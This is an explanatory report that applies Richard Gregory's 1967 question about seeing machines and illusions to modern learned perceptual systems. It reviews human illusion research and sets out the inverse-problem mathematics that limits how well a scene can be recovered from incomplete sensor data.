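# Whether Learned Perceptual Systems Form Interpretations Their Human Users Cannot Verify

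## The question and the 1967 argument behind it

A learned perceptual system is a program that turns sensor data into a description or an image of a scene, using rules learned from training data. Such systems clean up fast MRI scans, draft written findings from chest X-rays and build three-dimensional models from single photographs. In most of these jobs, the sensor data are sparse enough to fit more than one possible scene. The system chooses one using a prior, which is a set of assumptions, made before the current data arrive, about how likely different scenes are. The prior fills in what the sensors left out, sometimes incorrectly. The question is whether the people who rely on the output can tell when that has happened.

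Richard Gregory, a British vision psychologist, asked an early version of this question in his 1967 paper "Will Seeing Machines Have Illusions?". He argued that a seeing machine sent to an alien world would either become hard to understand or be "riddled by illusions". Machines of the time could see very little, so he based his case mostly on how people see. Several steps of his argument are easier to follow with a present-day system as an example.

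### From pixels to a sentence

A vision-language model accepts images and text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a primer on these models, describes how they usually process an image. An encoder cuts the image into non-overlapping squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels. In a colour image, each square of that size holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3), which a learned linear map turns into a vector. A transformer, a network in which every element of a sequence can draw on every other, then revises the vectors until each one reflects the surrounding image as well as its own square. These vectors are a representation, the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input, and a person who printed them out would see long rows of decimals.

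The next stage reduces the number of patches by merging neighbouring ones. The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that merges them in blocks of *s* by *s*, so $N_p$ patches become $N_v = N_p/s^2$ visual tokens. With two-by-two blocks, a quarter of the original number remain. A projector then converts the merged tokens to the width that the language model uses, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the instruction.

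Then it writes. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on generating radiology reports from chest X-rays, describes how each new token depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has already written. In symbols, with *v* for the image tokens, *u* for the prompt and $r_t$ for the report's token at position *t*:

$$p(r \mid v,u)=\prod_t p(r_t \mid v,u,r_{<t})$$

The last term, $r_{<t}$, means that a word can be probable either because of something in the X-ray or because it usually follows the preceding words in radiology reports. The finished sentence looks the same in both cases.

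The prior comes from training, much of which consists of filling in gaps. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes masked learning, in which engineers remove much of a video clip and train the model to recover it. VideoMAE reconstructs the missing pixels, while V-JEPA predicts the representation of the hidden region rather than its pixels. Under such objectives, leaving the gap blank counts as a wrong prediction. Where the training target comes from a second, already trained network, the survey adds, the new model inherits that network's biases. According to *World Models* (2026), V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video, after which fewer than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video were enough to turn it into a planner for physical robot arms.

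So the output goes beyond the input by design. *SAM 3D* (2025) presents a model that produces the full shape, texture and layout of objects from natural images, including the sides that faced away from the camera. Yao, Li and Mou (2025), in *SAM 3D for 3D Object Reconstruction from Remote Sensing Images*, gave the same model single overhead pictures with one building marked out in each. Its first stage predicts a coarse shape and a position, and its second adds fine surface detail. An overhead picture shows the roof but little of the walls, so most of the walls have to come from the prior. Text can also go beyond its input, even though a sentence takes up far less storage than an image. For example, "no fracture" is a claim about a bone, but the X-ray plate records only how much radiation got through.

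Gregory used the term "perceptual hypothesis" for the scene that a perceiver settles on. It goes beyond the information the senses provide, just as a scientific hypothesis goes beyond its data.

### Illusion, hallucination, verification

Some perceptual hypotheses are wrong, but the terms for them are not settled. In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, Gregory (1997) admitted that "illusion" is hard to define. If the word covered every gap between appearance and physics, nearly all perception would count, so he preferred to limit it to systematic discrepancies from simple measurements, such as those made with a ruler, a photometer or a clock. He also separated illusions by cause. A mirage is caused by bent light, while a hollow mask looks like an ordinary face because the brain misapplies its knowledge that faces are hardly ever hollow. Even viewers who know the mask is hollow see it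 as convex, despite the shading and, until they come within a metre or so, despite the depth signals from both eyes.

The hollow mask is the kind of case that matters for machines, so this report uses "illusion" to mean a systematic error that a perceiver makes by applying a normally reliable rule of interpretation to a scene the rule does not fit.

Tyler (2022), in *The Nature of Illusions*, defines an experience as an illusion if the person having it can personally verify, in the same sensory domain, that it is aberrant. A stick that looks bent in water is an illusion because anybody can pull it out and look again. The Ames room is a harder case. It is a trapezoidal room that, seen through one peephole, produces the same image as a rectangular room, so two people of equal height in its far corners look very different in size. Rogers, another vision researcher, had argued in 2010 that this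 is not an illusion because the light at the peephole supports no other interpretation. Tyler answered that the viewer can ask the two people to change places and see their apparent heights change as they walk. On his account, that procedure is part of what makes the room an illusion, and a description of the light at the peephole leaves it out.

From this he concluded that an experience can turn out to be true, turn out to be illusory, or have no procedure for verifying it. He held that in the last case the question of truth is meaningless. His main example is colour, which he regards as a code for light that is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

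The scheme applies to machines with two changes. First, the question of whether an interpretation is true keeps its meaning even when the user cannot check it. If a program draws the back wall of a building and nobody can walk round to look, the user does not know whether the drawing is right, but the wall still has a shape. Second, in Tyler's cases the same creature sees and checks, whereas here the machine produces the interpretation and a person has to check it. Verification therefore means establishing whether an interpretation is true without relying on the system that produced it, which rules out using the machine's own report of its confidence.

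Imaging researchers mostly use the term "hallucination", meaning a realistic detail in a system's output that is absent from the scene. *CHEM* (2025) reports that earlier work used the term similarly, for realistic-looking details missing from the ground truth, an independent record of the actual scene. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) separates hallucination from plain inaccuracy. Blur and missing texture lower the quality of an image but add no false content. A hallucination looks like meaningful content, but it comes from the reconstruction procedure and has no support in the measurement. The paper then distinguishes two types. Type I covers artefacts that a viewer can often spot in the image alone. Type II, the kind Gregory worried about, covers details that look perfectly reasonable until someone compares them with the ground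 truth.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a medical example from earlier work on accelerated MRI. Two patients' accelerated brain scans had less noise than the standard ones, but they also showed new marks in the temporal lobes that a doctor could mistake for disease. Other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there. Without those images, the accelerated scans would have been more persuasive than the standard ones because they were less noisy.

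An easier test, the consistency check, does not require examining the patient again. It tests whether the reconstructed scene would have produced the data that the sensor measured, so it catches reconstructions that contradict the data. It cannot distinguish the true scene from one with a false detail if both belong to the feasible set, which is the set of all realistic scenes that could have produced the measurement, because every scene in that set passes.

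Illusions and hallucinations overlap but differ. Seeing the hollow mask as convex distorts a real object, while an invented lesion is an addition to the image. Hallucinations can also occur in ordinary settings. A prior that is right about nearly every patient in a hospital can still cause a system to add normal tissue to the scan of a patient who lacks it.

### How the argument runs

Gregory drew on the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1866 described visual perceptions as unconscious inferences. On his account, the eyes deliver fragmentary signals, and the brain uses past knowledge to infer what is probably there, without the perceiver noticing. The American psychologist J. J. Gibson held instead that the light around an observer already contains the information the observer needs, and that perception picks it up directly. If Gibson is right, Gregory's argument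 fails at its first step, because a perceiver who needs no stored knowledge cannot misapply any. Gregory objected that on Gibson's account nobody could recognise a new kind of object, such as a telephone.

The 1967 paper argues for inference using the example of an ellipse. Suppose the image in the eye is an ellipse half as high as it is wide. A distant round plate tilted back by 60 degrees would produce that image, because tilting a disc by an angle θ shortens one axis by the factor cos θ, and cos 60° is one half. An oval plate of the same proportions seen face-on would also produce it, as would a plate twice the size at twice the distance. Infinitely many other combinations of shape, tilt and distance would too, and nothing in the image shows which one caused it. Yet people immediately see a plate lying on a table.

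Gregory proposed that they manage it by looking things up. He pictured the brain's knowledge as a set of file cards on objects. The sensory signal selects a card, and the card supplies the rest. His *Perceptual illusions and brain models* (1968) explains why this would be useful to an animal. An animal needs to know whether a thing is food or poison, hard or soft, friend or enemy, and none of these is a property of an image. Look-up also needs little sensory information. Gregory cited an estimate that people take in only about 15 bits of information a second, which is too little to describe a scene but may be enough to select a card.

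Retrieving a card brings up everything written on it, including details that don't apply to the object in view. Gregory's example was feathers "seen" on the wings of aircraft. If a perceiver's only card for large winged things in the sky is the card for birds, it will retrieve feathers along with the wings, and nothing in its experience will distinguish the imagined feathers from the real wings.

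Gregory's driver, blinded for a moment by oncoming headlamps, keeps steering and usually stays on the road because a stored model of the road continues to guide the hands. Gregory counted this among the advantages of stored models, which keep working through a gap in the input and cancel out reaction time by predicting. Engineers now look for the same property. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared four video models by connecting each to the same planner in a simulated manipulation task. Only the approach that predicts representations came close to complete success, and it stayed effective when the observations were degraded. The same ability endangers the driver if the road bends during the dazzle, because the driver will confidently follow the stored road into the verge.

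Gregory argued in 1968 that perceptual illusions arise from the problem of perception rather than from accidental limitations of the brain. Any system that infers from an image what the image does not contain must use an imperfect solution, so he expected similar illusions in efficiently designed seeing machines. It is close to a truism that a system that guesses will sometimes guess wrong, but we can expect its errors to resemble ours only if it has learned similar regularities from a similar world. Gregory's own evidence, from comparisons between cultures and from a man who gained his sight as an adult, suggested that illusions depend on early experience, which is a reason to expect different perceivers to have different illusions.

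The closing thought experiment puts the machine somewhere with different regularities altogether. As long as a probe only sends pictures home, people do the seeing. Gregory's machine does the seeing itself and sends back what it has concluded. *And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024), a philosophical paper on machine vision, finds the same change in current practice: in older systems the machine delivered features and a person interpreted them, while today the machine both perceives and interprets, and people take the resulting knowledge and put it to use. (They may still question or verify it, the paper allows.)

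If the machine learns in the alien world, it writes new cards for the objects it meets there. Its messages come to rely on knowledge that nobody on Earth has, so we find them hard to understand. If it does not learn and keeps the cards it left with, its messages use our categories and are easy to read, but many of them are false, like the claim that aircraft have feathers. The machine we understand best is therefore the one that has failed to adapt, so the clarity of its messages is no reason to trust them.

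Gregory's dilemma is perhaps too neat. Its two alternatives are best read as the ends of a range, because learning comes in degrees. A machine with half its cards rewritten might send messages that are partly obscure and partly false. The dilemma also assumes that people do not learn, but a machine that sent its pictures along with its conclusions would give them the means to build up cards of their own.

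In 1971 he extended the idea to machines whose inner "fictions" differ from ours. A fiction here is the internal account of the world that a perceiver works from, and it need not be mistaken. Two perceivers could both get about successfully using accounts that have little in common. This version no longer needs the alien planet. A machine on Earth with different sensors, tasks or training history might already have such fictions, so experiments could test the argument.

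### Three ways for a report to fail its reader

Gregory's argument conflates three problems that a machine's report can have. The report may be unintelligible, so that its users cannot work out what it claims. It may be false, or it may be uncheckable, meaning that its users understand the claim but have no independent way to find out whether it is true.

Whether people can understand a report, whether it is accurate, and whether they can check it are separate questions. The probe might report "class 41 ground ahead", where class 41 is a category it formed on the spot. Nobody at home would know what that means, yet the report could be accurate. It might even be testable. If every earlier vehicle that drove onto class 41 ground sank, the controllers would have learned something about the category without sharing the machine's concept. The probe might instead report "there is a lake behind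 the ridge", which everyone would understand. Whether or not the lake exists, the controllers can check this report only if a second probe can fly over the ridge.

The dilemma leads only to the first two failures, unintelligible reports from a machine that learns and false reports from one that does not. Neither failure makes the reports uncheckable. Even if Gregory's premises about ambiguity, misapplied knowledge and foreign concepts are all true, a second probe with a camera and a measuring rod would still expose the illusions one after another. The Ames room shows the same thing at a smaller scale. The light at the peephole is equally ambiguous for every viewer, but a viewer who can ask people to change places can resolve the ambiguity, while one who can ask nothing cannot.

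The third failure therefore needs a further premise, that the user has no access to the scene except through the machine. The argument leaves this premise unstated, but it holds on a distant planet, where there is nobody else to ask. In other settings, someone has to argue for it case by case. Access can also be limited in practice. A hospital could repeat every scan by a slower method but will repeat only a few. Those few give a useful error rate, but they do not show whether a particular scan that was not repeated is accurate. The rate also applies only as long as new patients resemble those in the sample.

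### The five assumptions

Put in a form that evidence can bear on, the extended argument assumes the following.

1. *Data underdetermine the scene.* The ellipse makes this plain for one still image in one eye. A second eye, a step to the side or an outstretched hand removes many of the candidates. The assumption has to hold for the data that real machines receive, and for the details that their users care about.

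2. *Knowledge fitted to one environment misleads in another.* An unfamiliar environment is any set of conditions that differs from those in which the system acquired its prior. Some knowledge travels well (the geometry of a tilted disc is the same on every planet), so the damage depends on which regularities change. It also depends on whether the system registers the change and holds back.

3. *A machine's learned knowledge will differ from ours.* This is plausible for a machine that grew up, so to speak, on another world. It is much less obvious for one that learned from photographs people took and captions people wrote.

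4. *People understand a report only where they share the knowledge behind it.* "Understand" is doing two jobs here. A driver can grasp the warning "ice ahead" with no idea how the car detected ice. Following the claim takes less shared knowledge than following the grounds for it, and Gregory's conclusion is more worrying if even the claim is lost.

5. *The user has no other access to the scene.* Gregory's planet makes this true by stipulation. On Earth it may hold for some uses of machine perception and fail for others, and it can fail slowly, when the check exists but arrives after the decision.

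False reports of the kind Gregory had in mind require the first and second assumptions. Unintelligible reports require the third and fourth. Uncheckable reports require the first and fifth, because if the data determined the scene, anyone with a copy of the data and a sound method could work it out without the machine. So a finding that networks and people encode scenes in much the same way would count against the third assumption and make machine reports easier to follow. It would not make them more likely to be true, and a human reader who shared the machine's prior might well fill in the same missing wall.

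## What studies of human sight say about the argument's examples

Gregory drew his examples from people with unusual visual histories: a man who gained his sight in middle age, Zulu observers who grew up among round houses, and people blind from birth. The examples are relevant to the second of the five assumptions, that knowledge fitted to one environment misleads in another, and to the fourth, that people understand a report only if they share the knowledge behind it. Most of the examples look weaker now than they did in 1967.

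### The man who could not draw the front of a bus

Gregory and Wallace (1963), in *Recovery from Early Blindness*, described a man they called S.B., who lost effective sight at about ten months old and received corneal grafts about fifty years later. In January 1959, 48 days after the first operation, they showed him well-known illusions in hospital and asked him to draw.

He first drew a cobbler's hammer, a tool he knew by touch but had never seen. Then, at their suggestion, he drew a bus. He had already seen several buses and could confidently name them by sight. His drawing left out the bonnet and radiator, at the front of the bus, which a blind man has good reason not to explore by touch. He drew the wheels with spokes, although the buses he had seen had disc wheels. He drew buses again six months and a year later, without the spokes. The last drawing included lower-case lettering, which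 he had learned only after gaining his sight, but the front was still missing.

The spokes loosely resemble the feathers that Gregory imagined on aircraft, a detail from an old card added to a new object. But S.B. told the researchers that he knew buses had hub wheels and had drawn cart wheels because he did not know how to draw the other kind. He was also unhappy about the missing front. He could therefore point to faults in his own drawing, unlike a perceiver who sees feathers on an aircraft and has no idea that anything is wrong. He was also drawing from memory, and Gregory and Wallace concluded only that he seemed unable to recall specifically visual information, even though he could use vision to recognise things.

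The illusion tests come closer to the question of what he saw.

| Test | What most people see | What S.B. reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hering figure | Straight parallel lines bow apart | Wavered, then called both lines straight |
| Zöllner figure | Parallel lines look out of parallel | All parallel |
| Poggendorff figure | A slanting line looks displaced where a bar interrupts it | "All one line" |
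| Necker cube | A drawn cube flips in depth | No depth and no flipping |
| Müller-Lyer figure | A line with splayed fins looks longer than an equal line with folded-back fins | The usual illusion, but weaker |
| Model Ames room | Of two equal coins, the farther looks smaller | The same |

In the Müller-Lyer test, S.B. adjusted one line until it seemed to match the other. His average error was about 20 per cent of the standard length, compared with about 27 per cent for ten normally sighted people. (The monograph prints a slightly lower average for him than its four readings give.) Gregory and Wallace noted that some normally sighted people experience the illusion as weakly as he did.

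Gregory's later summaries made stronger claims. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, quote him writing in 1963 that the illusions were "largely absent" in S.B., and elsewhere that S.B. was not subject to them. The first statement is defensible for the line figures, but the second is wrong about the Müller-Lyer figure and the Ames room. Even the tests in which S.B. showed no illusion are hard to interpret, because he could hardly identify drawings of men and asked the researchers what "depth" meant. He may never have learned the rules that mislead other people, as Gregory thought, or he may have seen pictures too poorly to apply any rules to them.

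S.B. already knew a lot about the world when he gained his sight. He correctly read every number in a colour-vision test that hides digits among coloured dots, apparently because he knew the shapes of digits by touch. The encyclopedia entry *blindness, recovery from* concludes from such results that the senses seem to share a general knowledge base, which makes his case less relevant to how infants come to see. It also makes him a poor comparison for a visitor to an alien world, because he had lived in ours for fifty years.

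### Children tested two days after surgery

A charitable project in northern India later made a better experiment possible by offering free surgery to children with congenital cataracts, some of whom then took part in research. Gandhi, Kali and colleagues (2015), in *Immediate susceptibility to visual illusions after sight onset*, tested nine of these children, aged 8 to 16, on the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures. In the Ponzo figure, two equal bars lie across converging lines like railway tracks, and the upper bar looks longer. Surgeons replaced the clouded lens in one eye and covered the eye for 48 hours. The researchers then asked the children which of two lines was longer.

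Amir and Firestone report that every child experienced the Müller-Lyer illusion with every version of the figure. The group was also susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, and Gandhi's team concluded that neither illusion depends on visual experience. This conclusion contradicts the usual account, which Gregory shared, that people acquire these illusions by learning how flat patterns correspond to solid scenes.

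In 2022 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues objected that the sample was tiny, that the measure was crude and that nobody had established how much the children could see earlier in life. Amir and Firestone replied that if the children had been guessing, the chance of all nine responding as predicted would have been one in 512. Scientific American's *Illusions in the Formerly Blind* reports that the children's cataracts had let them see only hand movements close to their faces, far less than they would have needed to study the corners of rooms.

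The reply is evidence against the claim that visual experience is necessary for the illusion. It does not show whether experience makes the illusion stronger, because a forced choice between two lines reveals only the direction of the illusion. S.B.'s result, a weaker illusion in the usual direction, is compatible with both possibilities.

Some other illusions seem to need experience. In 1968 Gregory used the size-weight illusion, in which a small object feels up to 50 per cent heavier than a larger one of the same weight, as an example of expectations built up by handling things. *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion upon sight* describes a test of the illusion in people who had had cataract surgery. Those tested within six months of surgery called the smaller object heavier 60 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from guessing. Those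 tested later did so 91 per cent of the time, close to the 93 per cent of sighted people. This is roughly what Gregory would have predicted, although a result that does not differ reliably from chance is weak evidence that the illusion is absent.

*The size-weight illusion is unimpaired in individuals with a history of congenital visual deprivation* reached a different result on size and weight, and time since surgery may account for the difference. The paper also cites earlier work on illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the image contains none. In that work, people who had spent more than five or six months of infancy without patterned vision were worse at detecting these contours. But a lack of early input can damage a visual system as well as prevent it from learning, so a missing illusion does not prove a lack of learning.

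### The Zulu observers and the wrong apparatus

Gregory (1967) claims that Zulu observers see the Ames room correctly. The claim most likely comes from an experiment in Gordon Allport and Thomas Pettigrew's 1957 paper, subtitled "The Trapezoidal Illusion among Zulus". They used a rotating trapezoidal window, another of Adelbert Ames's devices, rather than the room. The window turns steadily but appears to swing back and forth, as Catchesides (1975) describes in *The illusion of apparent oscillation*, a thesis on the device. The usual explanation is that viewers take the trapezoid for a rectangular window seen at an angle, so its longer edge always looks nearer.

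Allport and Pettigrew compared rural Zulu boys with African and European city boys. Under the conditions that most favour the illusion, nearly as many rural boys as city boys reported the swinging. Under less favourable conditions, the rural boys reported it less often than the city boys. Gregory's example is therefore wrong about which device was used, and wrong to treat a difference found under some conditions as a general immunity.

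The claim about the room is odd as well as untested. A viewer at the peephole who had never seen a rectangular room would have no reason to prefer either a rectangle or the true trapezoid. Lacking the prior would therefore leave the viewer undecided rather than correct, unless something else in view helped, such as a person of known height.

S.B.'s case again fits the argument poorly. Gregory and Wallace had him look into a model Ames room with one eye while they held a halfpenny in each of its two back windows. He said the coin in the farther window looked smaller. When they replaced it with a penny, which is larger, he said the two coins matched. Normally sighted people say the same, and Gregory and Wallace were "considerably surprised". In a later study in Zambia using a miniature Ames room, people from more carpentered surroundings tended to be more susceptible to the illusion. That gives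 Gregory's general idea some support, but it concerns how strong the illusion is, not whether people have it at all.

### Do corners cause the Müller-Lyer illusion?

Gregory proposed that the Müller-Lyer illusion arises because its figures resemble the corners of buildings. The inside corner of a room, where the wall joint meets the ceiling and floor, looks like a line with fins that splay outward, while the outside corner of a house looks like a line with fins folded back. The brain normally enlarges whatever seems far away to compensate for distance, and Gregory suggested that the fins trigger this correction even in a flat drawing.

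Gregory's 1968 paper reports a test of whether the Müller-Lyer illusion is related to apparent depth. He lit the figures from behind in a dark box, so that observers could not see the flat surface, and used polarising filters to let only one eye see the figure. To show the depth they saw, observers placed a small movable light, visible to both eyes, at the apparent distance of different parts of the figure. Across twenty observers and a range of fin angles, apparent depth and the size of the length illusion correlated at better than 0.9, even though he measured the length illusion separately, on figures that looked flat. The result ties the illusion to perspective but does not show where the observers' perspective rule came from.

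A 1966 study by Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits seemed to show that susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion varies with culture. As Amir and Firestone describe the study, nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, most of them in Africa, looked at 12 Müller-Lyer drawings and said which line was longer in each. The groups classed as European were more susceptible than the others, and a few groups, including the San of southern Africa, barely experienced the illusion. The investigators suggested that carpentered surroundings, full of straight edges and right angles, strengthen or even produce the illusion. Gregory cited the work and wrote in 1965 that the Zulus, with their "circular culture" of round huts, did not suffer from such distortions.

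The Zulu data do not support him, because even in the published results the Zulu group was slightly more susceptible to the illusion than average. Segall's team had also excluded many respondents, in some groups more than half, including those who chose the line with splayed fins every time. The team treated that pattern as a sign of confusion, but a person who experienced the illusion strongly would answer the same way. The team acknowledged that including everyone would move the Zulu score closer to the Western ones.

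The buildings also fit the explanation poorly. The groups least susceptible to the illusion included labourers at a South African gold mine and the Bété of the Ivory Coast, who lived in rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows. In the study, only the Zulu and the San mainly used rounded dwellings. Each site's carpentry rating was based on one administrator's questionnaire.

Other cross-cultural results conflict. A 1970 South African experiment found rural Xhosa people more susceptible than urban ones, the reverse of the prediction. However, *A cross-cultural study of susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions*, a thesis, found that less acculturated people were generally less susceptible. It also found that encouraging people to think in perspective strengthened the Ponzo illusion only among the more acculturated, who were practised at seeing depth in pictures. This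 suggests that familiarity with pictures may matter more than the shape of people's houses.

Amir and Firestone think the Müller-Lyer illusion is innate and ancient, and they cite evidence beyond the faults of the 1966 study. In one experiment, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food, then chose the line with splayed fins when both were equally long. The fish had grown up among gravel and plants in a tank with transparent walls. The illusion also occurs in touch. People who trace a raised version with a finger misjudge it by about as much as people who look at it, and people blind from birth experience it too. This is a serious problem for Gregory's mechanism, because a corner projects a finned line into an eye, but nothing similar happens when a finger follows a ridge on paper.

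A third line of evidence is more favorable to him. In work from 2005 that Amir and Firestone discuss, Howe and Purves photographed natural landscapes and used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point. They then searched the images for places that matched the geometry of the figure. Where the fins splayed, the line in the image was more likely to come from a physically longer object. Adding built scenes made no difference. So the illusion might come from applying a sensible rule to the wrong scene, and the rule might have evolved in natural surroundings rather than been learned by growing up around corners. Amir and Firestone consider this explanation at least as plausible as individual learning, though they do not commit to it as a full explanation.

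Researchers who believe that culture affects vision have moved on to other illusions. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues compared an urban sample from the UK and US with people in a developing Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences across several illusions, including some in visual processes that researchers had assumed to be universal. The most striking result involves the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which people can find either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 per cent of UK and US participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first.

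This gap is too large to dismiss, and the case against the Müller-Lyer studies does not apply to it. But the Coffer pattern contains both shapes, so neither group was wrong or suffering an illusion that the other escaped. The finding shows that people with different backgrounds can settle on different perceptual hypotheses from the same image, which is relevant to Gregory's later idea of perceivers with different inner fictions.

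The cause is also uncertain. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* cautions that nobody has yet linked the Himba result to the shapes of buildings. In the same article, Amir acknowledges that upbringing guides attention and memory, and so can change what people report seeing. Villages and cities differ in schooling and printed pictures as well as architecture. The town sample helps by adding a point in between, but all three probably change together from village to town.

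### What blind people know about colour

Gregory also held that blind people cannot ultimately understand the sighted. If he was right, people might likewise be unable to understand a machine whose experience they do not share.

Ordinary conversation cannot settle the matter, because people may use the same word to mean different things. Gregory and Wallace remarked that a blind man will say he "saw" something in the paper when he has read it in braille. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University designed tasks that people could not complete just by using the right word.

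In *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked people blind from birth and sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour. Colour was also the property that sighted people found easiest to put into words, so the blind participants had probably not learned about animals by memorising descriptions. Their answers suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. For example, they gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

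*Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), a follow-up from the same group, examined how people explain the colours of objects. Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar inferences about invented objects. The blind participants did not know some facts about colour but understood how it works in the world.

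None of this amounts to knowing what yellow looks like, as Gregory could reply, but that is a demanding standard for understanding a report. Someone who knows that ripe and unripe bananas differ in colour, and why, can understand and use the sentence "these bananas are still green" without ever having seen green. The fourth assumption is therefore too strong as a general rule. However, a blind shopper may still need to ask someone or feel how soft the bananas are to check their colour.

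When S.B. correctly named a chair, Gregory and Wallace could not discover which features he had used to recognize it. They still understood his answer and could check it by looking at the chair.

### Why the step to machines is only an analogy

On the second assumption, Gregory treated two ideas as one, but the human evidence bears on them differently. The first is that perceivers apply rules that fail in some scenes. The illusions themselves show this, wherever the rules come from. The second is that individuals learn those rules from their surroundings, so different surroundings produce different illusions. The results from newly sighted children are strong evidence against this for the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo figures, but the size-weight and Coffer results leave it possible for other illusions.

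A learned perceptual system need not combine built-in structure and learning in the way human sight does. The children in India first saw clearly with a visual system that evolution had shaped over millions of years, and they shared it with the people who tested them. A network starts with the structure its engineers gave it and gets most of its prior from training data. People from different cultures may therefore agree about an illusion because they inherited a visual system that no machine has, so their agreement does not show that two machines trained on different data would agree. The human studies could also mislead in the other direction, because a network trained on human photographs might learn from them some of what people inherit.

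Engineers can also isolate the effect of visual experience more easily than researchers who study people, because they can train the same network twice and change only the pictures. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up in round houses, so they have to compare whole ways of life and argue about which part mattered.

The evidence on the fourth assumption transfers even less directly. Bedny's blind participants had spent their lives among sighted people who spoke their language and could answer their questions. They already knew what animals, fruit and road signs were for. Gregory's probe would report on things that nobody at home has encountered, so its readers would have no such background to reason from. A radiologist reading a program's description of a chest X-ray is in a much better position, because radiologists already know a good deal about chests.

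## Mathematical limits on recovering a scene from incomplete data

The first of the five assumptions, that sensor data leave the scene undetermined, concerns only a sensor and the scenes in front of it, so mathematicians can examine it without testing any observers. They call the task of working back from a measurement to its cause an inverse problem, and they write the measurement as

$$y = f(x) + e$$

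Here *x* is the scene and *y* is the measurement. The forward model *f* maps a scene to the reading a noiseless sensor would give, and *e* is the noise. A decoder is any method, whether a formula or a trained network, that estimates *x* from *y*.

Following Jacques Hadamard, mathematicians call an inverse problem well-posed if every measurement has a solution, the solution is unique, and it changes continuously with the measurement. Gregory's ellipse does not have a unique solution. *On the Existence of Optimal Set-Valued Decoders and Their Accuracy Bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023) studies problems of this kind.

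### A sensor that averages two pixels

Suppose a scene has only two pixels and the sensor reports only their average, which is 5. Ignoring noise for now, the scene could be two equal greys (5,5), a bright pixel beside a black one (10,0), or any other pair that adds up to 10.

The sensor cannot distinguish these scenes because raising the left pixel and lowering the right one by the same amount leaves their average unchanged. Changes that do not affect the reading, here (*t*, −*t*) for any *t*, form the null space, or kernel, of the forward model. Reducing the noise does not make these changes detectable. The null space can be very large in practice, as in MRI. An MRI scanner measures how strongly each spatial frequency is present in an image, and an image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of these values. A fast scan that collects a quarter of them leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions.

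Whether data determine a scene depends on which scenes occur in the world as well as on the sensor. If (5,5) and (10,0) are the only realistic scenes that average 5, they make up the whole feasible set for this reading. If every realistic scene had two equal pixels, the feasible set would contain only (5,5), and the same crude sensor would be enough to recover the scene. Gregory's first assumption can therefore be true of a sensor in one place and false of it in another.

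Older reconstruction methods took advantage of this. Gottschling and colleagues explain that the designers of these methods described realistic scenes mathematically, for example as images that a few numbers can specify, and assumed that no two of them would give the same noiseless measurement. When that assumption holds, a decoder can recover the scene with an error about as large as the noise. Learned methods usually have no such description. They are trained on examples and tend to reproduce all of them accurately, whether or not the sensor's measurements distinguish those scenes.

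The two scenes lie $\sqrt{5^2+5^2} \approx 7.07$ apart. Whatever single answer a decoder gives, its distances from the two scenes add up to at least 7.07, so it is at least about 3.54 away from one of them. A better decoder cannot lower this bound, because it receives the same 5 in both cases.

### What the prior contributes

Bayes' rule describes how a system should combine a measurement with what it assumed beforehand:

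$$p(x \mid y)=\frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

The prior is $p(x)$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that scene *x* would produce measurement *y*. The scenes (5,5) and (10,0) are both certain to produce a reading of 5, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. If 95 per cent of the training scenes are (5,5) and the rest are (10,0), the system outputs (5,5). This is the best guess available, and it is wrong one time in twenty if the scenes occur as often as they did in training.

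If the system is moved to a place where the two scenes are equally common, it still answers (5,5) but is now wrong half the time. The consistency check does not reveal the increase in errors, because (5,5) always fits a reading of 5. If the system also states its confidence, it still gives 95 per cent.

The system also could not detect the move from its own readings, which are all 5 in both places. In the more hopeful outcome of Gregory's dilemma, the machine learns the alien world and writes new cards. No learning algorithm would let the two-pixel machine do that, because the proportion of (10,0) scenes has no effect on its data. If engineers retrained it on its own answers, it would return (5,5) every time, with increasing confidence. Real sensors collect far more numbers, and a new environment will usually change some of them. But a machine with one fixed sensor still needs another source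 of information to learn the part of a scene that lies in the sensor's null space.

### Kernel size

The figures 7.07 and 3.54 are an instance of a general result. Take every pair of realistic scenes that could have produced the same measurement, allowing for noise, and find how far apart the most distant pair is. Gottschling and colleagues call this distance the worst-case kernel size:

$$\text{kersize}=\sup\{\,\lVert x-x'\rVert : f(x)+e=f(x')+e'\,\}$$

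The supremum (sup) is the largest value, or the limit if no pair reaches it. The kernel size is also the width of the widest feasible set. Gottschling and colleagues prove that the best possible decoder has a worst-case error between half the kernel size and the full kernel size. The lower bound follows from the argument about two distances that add up to at least 7.07. The upper bound holds because a decoder can always return a member of the feasible set, and no member is farther from the truth than the width of the set. Both bounds depend on the sensor, the noise and the realistic scenes, but not on the decoder.

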